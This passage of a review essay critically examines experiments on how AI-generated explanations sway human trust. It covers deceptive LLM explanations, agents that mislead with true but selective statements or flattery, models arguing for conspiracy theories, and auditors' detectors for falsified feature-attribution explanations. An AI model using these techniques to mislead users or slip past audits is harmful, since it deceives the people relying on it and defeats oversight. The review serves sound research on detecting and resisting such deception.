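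The paper also describes the comparison inconsistently. It defines the gap using unframed explanations of right answers, but its account of the experiment says that explanations of right and wrong answers followed the same template. If the second description is correct, the gap measures only the effect of correctness.

*Trust Me on This* (2026) had participants compare a better and a worse answer to the same query, first without explanations and then with them, so any change in trust came from the explanations or from judging the pair a second time. Their trust did not always match the quality of the answers.

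The texts in the study by Fan and colleagues were also more convincing than a random sample would have been. The researchers used other language models to check that each explanation had the intended features and to rate how trustworthy it seemed. They then removed the lowest-rated texts and those with invented reasoning. This suits a study of deliberate attacks, because an attacker would also discard weak texts. But explanations of a model's unintentional errors are not filtered this way, so people may trust those errors less than these results suggest.

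The system in the study was wrong three times out of four, which is unusual for the systems people use. Average trust fell from about 4.9 at the start of the session to 4.5 near the end, perhaps because participants had noticed some of the errors.

### Citations and neutral tone

Comparisons between framed explanations give better evidence about framing, as long as all the explanations support wrong answers. Fan and colleagues found that in nearly every subject, explanations with citations and statistics earned more trust than those with general concepts. In mathematics and logic, equations and proofs did about as well as citations. A neutral tone generally earned more trust than flattery or empathy, though tone made less difference in business and politics.

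The other two dimensions affected trust less consistently. Analogies and decisive features raised trust in subjects such as business, law and mathematics, but the reasoning mode made little difference in biology, medicine or the physical sciences. Visual emphasis clearly raised trust only in mathematics and logic.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the most trusted explanations resemble expert writing. This is plausible for citations, since a reader who doesn't look up a source can't tell whether it supports the claim, or even exists. Appeals to authority raised trust most consistently here, but the models that Ajwani and colleagues tested rarely made them unprompted.

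The paper's ranking of individual combinations of the four features is much less reliable. The paper says that nearly all of the most persuasive combinations used a neutral tone, but in the published list only six of the top ten did, the same number as in the bottom ten.

The ten lowest combinations all used equations or proofs, which appeared only in mathematics and logic. Wrong answers in that subject earned about a point less trust than right ones on average, so any combination with equations or proofs started at a disadvantage. The subject also had only 826 ratings of framed explanations for 126 possible combinations of seven reasoning modes, three evidence types, three styles and two formats. If the researchers spread the ratings evenly, each combination received six or seven, and its average would have a standard error of about three-quarters of a point.

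Two combinations in the list differ only in visual emphasis, yet one has a gap of +0.61 and the other −1.28. Another combination appears twice in the bottom ten, with a different value each time. With so few ratings, chance would produce differences this erratic.

### Hard questions and unfamiliar subjects

People spotted errors more easily in easy questions. On questions that GPT-4o had rated as easy, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On medium questions, trust was nearly equal, at 4.79 for wrong answers and about 4.88 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, at 4.72 against about 4.52.

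The results also differed greatly by subject.

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | 3.82 | 4.92 | −1.10 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |

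Readers who know nothing about a question should trust right and wrong answers equally, which would give a gap of zero. A lack of knowledge alone therefore does not explain the positive gaps in business and medicine. Framing, the removal of the least convincing texts, and wrong options that sounded better than the right ones could each have contributed.

Fan and colleagues propose that people defer to explanations in "fact-driven" subjects and examine them more closely when a question calls for logic or interpretation. The grouping is not very convincing, since history depends on facts as much as biology does. Participants may simply have known more about politics, history and law than about medicine. The paper analyses subject and difficulty separately, so the differences between subjects may also reflect easier questions in some of them.

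The paper describes people with less education and people who already trusted AI as the most vulnerable, but participants with a high-school diploma and those with a master's degree trusted wrong answers about equally, with average ratings of 4.37 and 4.38. Their trust in right answers averaged 4.63 and 4.95. The more educated participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones only because they trusted the right ones more.

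People who strongly trusted AI at the start rated wrong answers at 4.60, somewhat above the overall average. They rated right answers at 5.78, and the gap between their two ratings was the largest of any trust group. They were more willing to accept answers in general, but showed no sign of being worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What an explanation adds to a false label

A false statement can persuade people without any explanation. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn et al., 2025) separated the effect of an AI's verdict from the effect of its reasons. In one experiment, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the labels were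 wrong. One group saw only the labels, and the other also saw explanations. Another 610 people did the same with trivia.

One example in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, is a false headline claiming that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". According to the honest explanation, the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive one described a national bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", with a stop in Raleigh.

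The average ratings after people saw the AI's response can be worked out from the regression results that Danry and colleagues published.

| AI's response | False headlines | True headlines | False trivia | True trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 | 2.29 | 3.81 |
| Correct label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 | 3.48 | 2.43 |
| Wrong label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | 3.47 | 2.25 |

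The label did most of the work. Replacing a correct label with a wrong one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by about a point. A deceptive explanation moved each rating by a further quarter of a point in the wrong direction. (The paper's text gives 0.32 and 0.72 for this extra effect, but those are interaction terms, which also include the effects of explanations elsewhere in the experiment.)

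The extra quarter-point reversed people's judgement. They still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones when they saw only a wrong label, but rated the false headlines higher when the label came with a deceptive explanation.

On trivia, explanations had no clear effect beyond that of the label. People probably have weaker opinions about trivia than about the news, so the label alone may have been enough to change their minds. The materials may also contain a mistake. The 2024 version lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If the experiment contained the same error as the printed example, participants who believed that "deceptive" explanation were right.

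Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by an extra 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, though they had not planned this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is. A simpler possibility is that first ratings were already mostly on the right side, so an honest explanation would leave little to change, while a deceptive one could move people's ratings a long way.

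### Whether the argument has to be valid

Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label is correct. The bus-tour explanation looks invalid, because a tour for one campaign does not show that the organisation announced an event with a different name. Participants believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid, by roughly a quarter of a point. Validity made no clear difference for true headlines.

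The finding is weak evidence that some readers notice when reasons do not support a conclusion. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, either valid or invalid, so differences between the headlines could have caused the result. The analysis was also supposed to cover only people who saw explanations, yet the published table lists all 11,780 headline ratings, about half of them from people who saw only labels. If the table is accurate, the result partly reflects ratings from people who had no argument to evaluate.

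The researchers used GPT-3, a model now several generations old, to generate five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. They ranked the explanations by relevance and lack of repetition, then checked the facts and logic by hand, keeping one of each kind for 28 headlines. The honest and deceptive texts did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so those features are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

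Newer models can write more coherent explanations, which might be more persuasive. But the selection had already removed GPT-3's least coherent explanations, so the improvement could be smaller than GPT-3's age suggests.

Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. By contrast, in the study by Fan and colleagues, people who relied on what they knew trusted wrong answers much less. Believing that one knows a subject may offer less protection than knowing the answer to the question.

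*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer both made people more likely to accept a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Participants could not check the solutions themselves.

### Misleading with true statements

An explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. In *Rethinking Explainable AI* (2025), Masters, Gallagher and colleagues tested whether a system that works against its user could use four findings about the explanations people like, taken from Tim Miller's 2019 review. People prefer explanations that select a few causes, compare one option with another and sound like conversation, and they take little interest in probabilities. Designers often use these findings to make AI systems easier to understand.

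They imagined a shop owner who pays a navigation service to send drivers past the shop. Fifty people looked at maps, where each route was marked with its travel time, and chose one. An AI agent then recommended a route that was usually slower, and participants could change their choice. Four agents gave different kinds of explanation:

- The exhaustive agent wrote at length about general matters such as traffic signals and topography. Everything it said was true, but none of it was about the route.
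- The contrastive agent compared its route only with slower ones and left out the better options.
- The statistical agent discussed general formulas for speed and distance.
- The sociable agent flattered the user's taste.

A fifth agent also made a poor recommendation, but it gave no explanation and listed the routes in a table, ranked by speed.

| Agent | Recommendations that changed a choice | Participants who would install it |
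|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Over 43% | 40% |
| Contrastive | Over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | 15% | 6% |
| Sociable | 18% | 4% |
| Ranked table, no explanation | 10.7% | Not reported |

Forty-four of the 50 participants changed their route at least once, even though the travel times were on the map. They may have assumed that the agent had considered something the times did not show, such as traffic signals. The exhaustive agent's text suggested this without stating it. The two agents that misled participants most often were also the two they most wanted in their own cars.

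The table-based agent gave no explanations, but its ranking also made the faster routes easier to see, so some of the difference between 10.7 and 43 per cent may come from the ranking. No condition used the same styles of explanation to support a good recommendation. The results therefore show that explanations led people to accept bad advice, but not whether people became worse at judging advice or just more willing to take it.

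### Flattery in conversation

Flattery did badly in both of these settings. The sociable agent changed fewer than a fifth of choices, and Fan and colleagues found that people generally trusted flattering explanations less than neutral ones. Flattery may work better in conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss difficult reasoning questions with AI advisors for up to five minutes each. Flattery had the strongest association with success of any strategy the advisors used.

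A compliment in a conversation can respond to what the person has just said, which may make it more convincing than praise in a prepared text. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so advisors may have more often complimented people who were already starting to agree with them.

These experiments also separate the effect of argument from that of correctness better than the trust gap does, because the same kind of advisor argued for true answers in some conversations and false ones in others. Arguing for the truth gave the advisors little advantage, and only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. Without feedback on their answers, participants were persuaded 48 per cent of the time by an advisor that was always wrong and 38 per cent of the time by one that was always right. With feedback after each question, the always-wrong advisor persuaded them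 21 per cent of the time and the always-right one 67 per cent.

The questions were so hard that people in a preliminary test, choosing between two options, answered only 47 per cent correctly. Most participants therefore had little knowledge to help them resist a false argument. The truth might have a larger advantage on easier questions.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) applied a similar design to beliefs outside the classroom. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a model that argued for it or against it. When the model argued for a theory, it made participants more inclined to believe it. Differences between committed believers and sceptics could not explain this result, because everyone began undecided. The researchers then used a second conversation to correct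 the model's false claims.

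## When readers catch errors, and which displays help them

A reader is often the only check on a misleading explanation. Most of the experiments described so far measured what people believed or accepted, without asking them to look for mistakes. Other researchers have asked readers whether an explanation contains an error, or have changed the display, for example by adding counterarguments or links to sources, or by making the layout clearer. Some of these changes improve readers' discrimination (d′). Others only make readers more cautious (a higher c), so they catch more errors but also reject more correct answers.

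### Which errors readers notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in reasoning traces and asked 800 people to find them. Each person saw one moral situation, presented as a picture and a short description, with a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

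The researchers started from traces written by GPT-4V, which another model and two human annotators had checked for errors. They used a language model to find the sentences that mattered most to the verdict, then altered one. To create an omission, they deleted the sentence and smoothed over the gap. To create a contradiction, they negated its main claim so that it conflicted with an earlier step. To create a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

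| Planted error | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

If reports of an error in the clean traces count as false alarms, d′ is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for hallucinations and 0.7 for omissions.

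Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details because the reader has to work out what the text should have contained. Park and colleagues also suggest that readers fill the gap, as people do when a speaker leaves out an obvious premise, without asking whether the missing premise is true. They acknowledge that some of the deleted steps may have been too obvious to need stating. Readers who reported no error in those cases had not missed a real problem, so the detection rate for serious omissions may be higher than the measured rate. Omissions were also the hardest errors for six vision-language models to detect when given the same task.

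Omissions also seem to be the most common error in unaltered traces. GPT-5.2 classified the errors in six models' traces for 200 scenarios, and the paper reports omissions in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of the traces. That range is probably a share of the errors, since the paper also reports an error rate of 23 per cent for GPT-5.2.

These detection rates may be higher than those in ordinary use. Each person had only one trace to read and was asked about errors, which encourages people to look for them. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice isn't asked that question.

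### When readers agree with the verdict

People's trust in the system correlated strongly (0.82) with their agreement with its verdict. Those who missed a planted error rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, almost the same as people who had read a clean trace. Those who noticed the error rated them at 3.30 and 1.99. In 27.5 per cent of the omission cases, the reader missed the error and rated agreement or trust at 5 or more. This happened about half as often with contradictions and hallucinations.

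Park and colleagues note that this does not show that agreement makes people less attentive. People may have lowered their ratings because they found an error, or they may have disliked the verdict and looked for flaws in the reasoning.

The researchers also varied the verdict, which gives better evidence. Half of the verdicts matched the moral judgement recorded in the dataset and half contradicted it. The table shows how many people reported an error in each case.

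| Planted error | Verdict matched the dataset | Verdict contradicted the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

People reported more errors when the verdict contradicted the dataset, even if the trace had none. Their ability to tell traces with errors from those without, measured by d′, fell from about 1.3 to 0.6 for omissions and from about 1.9 to 1.5 for contradictions. The disagreement seems to have only made people more willing to report an error.

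The fall in d′ is uncertain because each percentage comes from about 100 people, so 4 per cent is only about four people. It is also debatable whether reporting an error in a clean trace with a bad verdict counts as a false alarm, since a reader could reasonably suspect that the reasoning went wrong somewhere. Still, the table shows that people who find a verdict acceptable report fewer of the errors behind it. Readers who find a wrong answer plausible therefore have less reason to examine the explanation, and they are also the most likely to act on that answer.

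Confident wording reduced error reports too. People reported an error in 40.5 per cent of traces that used phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 47.0 per cent for neutral wording and 50.4 per cent for hedged wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

These percentages appear to include the clean traces, because their average of about 46 per cent is close to the 48 per cent average for all four kinds of trace and well below the 58 per cent for the three flawed kinds. Some of the fall may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors, but these figures do not show that it made them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

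### When the answer is right but the explanation is wrong

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the reader is right to accept the answer. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied 160 people who made decisions with advice from an AI. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, people learned flawed reasoning from it and then did worse when they had to perform the task without the AI, which the paper calls a misinformation effect.

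Measures of overreliance cannot detect this harm, because they count only the wrong answers that people accept. A trainee might accept a correct diagnosis but learn from the explanation to look for the wrong symptom. The diagnosis would count as a success, even though the trainee is now more likely to misdiagnose the next patient when working alone. The display experiments below measured people's decisions only while they had the AI's help, so they would have missed this effect.

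### Arguments for and against the answer

Most explanations give reasons only for the answer they accompany. A dual or contrastive explanation also gives reasons against it, which is meant to get readers to weigh the two sides.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) report an early test in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to be hard to judge. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, generated the explanations.

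The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, the third saw the claims with a ChatGPT explanation and its verdict, and the fourth saw the claims with both the passages and the explanation. The fifth saw the claims with two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. When ChatGPT gave a single explanation, its verdict was right for 78 per cent of the claims.

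| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies using the signal detection formulas. People count as accepting ChatGPT's verdict whenever their answer matched it, even in the groups that did not see the verdict. For example, if people were 35 per cent accurate when ChatGPT was wrong, they count as accepting 65 per cent of its wrong verdicts.

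When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who saw both sides were right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those who saw the one-sided explanation. But when the verdict was right, their accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the one-sided group. Seeing both sides made people less inclined to agree with ChatGPT (response bias, c, was much closer to zero) but no better at telling when it was right (sensitivity, d′, was almost identical).

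When two-sided explanations replaced one-sided ones, people's accuracy rose by 21 percentage points where the model's verdict was wrong but fell by 14 where it was right. The change therefore improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. ChatGPT was wrong 22 per cent of the time, so the change would lower people's accuracy by about six points.

One reason for the poor result is that ChatGPT could argue well for the false side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth, but the argument for it repeated that he ranked third. A reader who did not know the rankings could not tell which to believe.

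In other cases ChatGPT failed to argue for its assigned side, and both texts reached the same conclusion. About 27 per cent of the reasons people gave for their decisions mentioned this kind of agreement. A newer model might defend the false side better, which would remove this clue.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested a similar idea with newer models and harder questions, taken from the JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and knew enough physics, chemistry and mathematics to follow an explanation, but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

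The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw R1's full reasoning trace. A third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini. The fourth saw an after-the-fact explanation by DeepSeek V3 of why the answer was right, and the fifth saw a dual explanation, also by DeepSeek V3, with reasons for and against the answer.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
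|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| After-the-fact explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The researchers' figures do not support their conclusion that traces and after-the-fact explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only dual explanations improve discrimination. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The trace group's d′ was slightly higher than the dual group's. The summary group also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, an improvement the paper attributes to dual explanations alone.

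The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 per cent, among people who saw only the answer. It was 43.9 per cent with after-the-fact explanations, 43.6 with summaries, 41.9 with traces and 40.9 with dual explanations. The researchers suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it. If so, even the one-sided explanations gave readers some useful information.

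The study is too small to rank the displays. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so its standard error is about five percentage points. Dual explanations lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by seven points compared with the answer alone, but the standard error of that difference is also about seven points.

People accepted fewer wrong answers with the dual explanation than with the after-the-fact one (47 per cent instead of 58), but also fewer right ones (68 per cent instead of 74). Si and colleagues found much the same pattern. The change was mainly in response bias (c), and the small rise in sensitivity (d′) could easily be due to chance.

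The arguments against an answer could still help a careful reader. In one example, R1 correctly solved an integral. The case against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve the result, but did not identify any in the solution. A reader could take the lack of a definite objection as a sign that the answer was right. The experiment did not test whether people read the arguments this way.

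Participants also said whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the after-the-fact explanations, 72 per cent of the dual explanations, 64 per cent of the summaries and 57 per cent of the traces. But the after-the-fact explanations came from a different model, which was given only the question and the answer. The traces were the only texts that R1 itself had produced before answering. A trace may not be a faithful account either, but these ratings do not measure how much access readers had to R1's reasoning.

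Finding a trace helpful was also a poor sign that the answer was right. People accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent of the time when they did not, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (56 per cent, against 67 per cent).

The effect of the displays also depended on what people knew. When people said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw no explanation judged R1's answer correctly 80 per cent of the time, and no display did better. When people said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was 47 per cent with the answer alone, 51 per cent with an after-the-fact explanation, and between 57 and 59 per cent with the other three displays. These subgroups are small, but it makes sense that people who can solve a problem gain little from an explanation.

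### Access to sources and evidence

Sources let readers check an answer without relying on the model's own arguments. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* tested them with 308 people, who each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Depending on the question, people saw Theta's answer alone or with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

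| Added to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so the false answers tended to sound more plausible.

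Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept Theta's answers. With sources, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, with little change in c. The effect of sources on agreement differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002), which is good evidence of better discrimination. People accepted 68 per cent of wrong answers when they had sources alone, and 77 per cent when they also had an explanation.

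It is less clear how the sources helped, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but did not open them and about 20 per cent when there were no sources. People chose whether to open a source, so part of the difference may be that more careful people did so more often.

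The links all led to real, relevant pages, which the researchers found mostly accurate. False or irrelevant sources could have the opposite effect, since some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible. Fan and colleagues found that citations and statistics in an explanation increased trust in wrong answers. A citation helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it leads to good evidence and at least some readers check it.

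Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People still accepted 69.7 per cent of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones.

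The researchers did not plant these contradictions, so other differences between the three questions and the remaining nine could explain some of the gap. No explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment cannot show whether people would also reject right answers with self-contradictory explanations.

Contradictions also helped people catch errors in the experiment by Si and colleagues. When people rejected a wrong one-sided explanation, the most common reason, given in about 41 per cent of cases, was that it contradicted itself. One claim, worded oddly on purpose, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then confirmed it by saying that Hughes died in Massachusetts and that his grave was in the Bronx. A reader could catch this mistake without knowing anything about Hughes.

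Sources may help people judge an answer while misleading them about how the model reached it. Before the main experiment on Theta, the researchers asked 16 people to think aloud while they used ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations as at least a partial account of how it had reached its answers. Some said they did so because the explanation cited sources, and others because it was set out in steps. But a model can cite a source that supports an answer without having used that source to reach it.

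People are more likely to check evidence when it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues put two evidence documents in the same window as the AI's verdict, so nobody had to leave the task to read them. Of the 208 participants, 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. With Theta, people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they had links. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the placement of the evidence may not explain the whole difference.

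Participants said they had used the evidence in 68 per cent of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 52 per cent. They used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, though choosing to do more research did not necessarily mean they thought a verdict was wrong.

Everyone in that experiment had access to the evidence, so it cannot show how much the evidence improved their judgement. Si and colleagues did include a group without evidence. Discrimination was clearly better among people who saw Wikipedia passages (d′ = 0.91) than among those who saw only the claim (d′ = 0.25).

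The improvement took time. People averaged 2.5 minutes per claim with passages, 1.0 minute with a ChatGPT explanation, and 2.7 minutes with both. With both, they were right on 43 per cent of the claims that ChatGPT had judged wrongly, compared with 54 per cent with passages alone. Adding the explanation made people more willing to accept ChatGPT's verdict but barely changed how well they could tell correct verdicts from wrong ones (d′).

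Readers also need a way to judge the evidence. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. Others said they could not fully trust evidence without knowing where it came from. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less often (a correlation of −0.29).

### Layouts that show the steps

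A clearer layout can help readers find errors without giving them any new information. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 undergraduates at two American universities. The students checked solutions to school mathematics problems, such as finding the area of a bathroom floor from the number and size of its tiles.

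Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. The plain format showed the reasoning as ordinary text. The second also used text, but highlighted the important numbers in colour and revealed one step at a time. The third presented the reasoning as simple computer code, and the fourth as a graph with lines connecting each quantity to the ones calculated from it. All but the plain format were interactive and placed a summary of the problem beside the solution.

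Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, each of a different kind, such as a wrong calculation, a faulty unit conversion or a missing step. Students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
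| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The first column of results does not show whether students could tell wrong solutions from correct ones or were just more inclined to reject solutions. A student who rejected every solution would have scored 90 per cent, better than any of the groups. Each student saw only one correct solution, so there is also little evidence on whether the interactive formats led students to reject more correct solutions.

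The share of wrong steps identified is more informative. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a suspicious student who guessed would have picked the step with the error about 14 to 25 per cent of the time. The rise from 66.1 to 85.2 per cent therefore suggests that the graph helped students find the errors and did not simply make them more suspicious.

The paper's statistics probably contain a mistake, because the overall test result is exactly the same for accuracy, error location and time. The separate comparisons between formats are more useful. All three interactive formats beat plain text on both accuracy and error location, but they did not differ reliably from one another in accuracy. None of the differences in time was statistically significant. Each interactive format combined several changes, so the experiment cannot show whether the colours, the summary or the step-by-step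 display contributed most to the improvement.

Zhou and colleagues also found no significant difference between the formats for any single kind of error. It is therefore unclear whether a graph helps readers notice missing steps, which readers of moral reasoning had the most trouble catching.

The students could probably have solved these problems themselves, so they could check a step once a layout drew their attention to it. The high school graduates who judged R1's exam answers mostly could not do such checks. A graph might have shown them how one step led to the next, but they would still have had to work out whether each step was valid.

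## Checking an explanation against the model's behaviour

A wrong step in an explanation is a reason to doubt the answer, but researchers have to experiment on the model to find out whether the explanation correctly reports how the model reached that answer. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. If the explanation is correct, the model should approve at least some otherwise identical applicants with higher incomes, and researchers can test this by changing the income.

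### Altering the decision, the explanation or both

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, imagined a deceiver who controls what a system reports and an auditor who tries to catch the deception. (A conference published the paper in 2022.) The explanations are a form of highlighting. Every feature of the input, such as a word in a text or a field on a form, has a weight that shows how strongly it supports the decision. A bank that uses a loan model could report four combinations:

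- The bank reports the model's real decision and the real weights.
- The bank reports a different decision, with weights that support it. The model approves an applicant, but the bank reports a refusal and highlights whatever in the application counts against approval.
- The bank reports the real decision but alters the weights, for example to hide that the model used the applicant's nationality.
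- The bank reports a different decision and also alters the weights.

The paper gives several motives for misleading users with explanations. A company might want to hide its use of forbidden information or protect its trade secrets, and a bank employee might refuse a loan to someone she dislikes and blame the model.

### What the outputs alone can reveal

Suppose the bank reports the opposite of every decision the model makes, and each time highlights the features that favour the reported decision. An auditor who sees only the applications, reported decisions and highlighting cannot detect this.

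To see why, suppose a second bank has an honest model, identical to the first bank's except that "approved" and "refused" were swapped in its training records. For every applicant, the honest model produces the same decision and highlighting that the first bank reports. The auditor sees the same output from both banks, so a verdict based on that output alone must be the same for both, and wrong for one of them. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs some knowledge of lending, such as that lenders usually approve people with high incomes and few debts.

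Leaving out a feature is easier to expose. Suppose the bank reports its decisions truthfully but gives nationality a weight of zero in every explanation. If the auditor finds two applications that differ only in nationality, and the model has approved one and refused the other, then nationality must have changed the decision and the zero weight is false. The auditor can prove this without knowing anything about lending.

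The proof assumes that the model always makes the same decision about the same application. A language model's decision can vary between runs, so a tester has to run both versions many times and compare how often each decision occurs.

The auditor also needs two applications that differ only in nationality. An auditor who can submit applications can copy a real one and change the nationality, but one who has only past records depends on finding such a pair among them. Checking every possible application is impractical, because a form with 30 yes-or-no fields allows more than a billion combinations. And if the model uses postcodes as a substitute for nationality, changing the nationality field may reveal nothing.

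### Detectors for altered highlighting

Schneider and colleagues built three detectors and tested them on two text classifiers. One sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 87 per cent accuracy, and the other sorted abstracts of scientific papers into seven subjects with 75 per cent accuracy. They used Grad-CAM, an established method, to calculate each word's weight in the honest explanations.

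The researchers falsified the weights in two ways. To create omissions, they picked random words that together carried a chosen share of the total weight and set their weights to zero. To create distortions, they multiplied every weight by a random number between 1 − k and 1 + k. When k is 0.2, for example, each weight changes by up to 20 per cent.

The researchers trained the supervised detector, a neural network, on examples labelled honest or deceptive. Each example included the text, the highlighting and the reported decision. On new examples, the detector's accuracy rarely rose above 60 per cent when the alterations were very slight (guessing would give 50 per cent). It exceeded 90 per cent once the alterations passed a certain strength.

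These results depend on favourable conditions. The detector trained on deceptions made with the same method as the test examples, and a real deceiver would not supply labelled samples. The researchers also used only texts that the original classifier had labelled correctly, so every altered decision was wrong. A detector could catch these errors by learning to classify the texts itself, without using the highlighting.

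The other two detectors need no labelled deceptions. In the consistency check, the auditor trains a set of stand-in models to reproduce the reported decisions. The paper used 35, which differed in their design and in how much of the data they saw. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

1. Apply Grad-CAM to every stand-in and average the weight that each word receives.
2. Measure how far each stand-in's weights lie from that average, using the mean squared difference.
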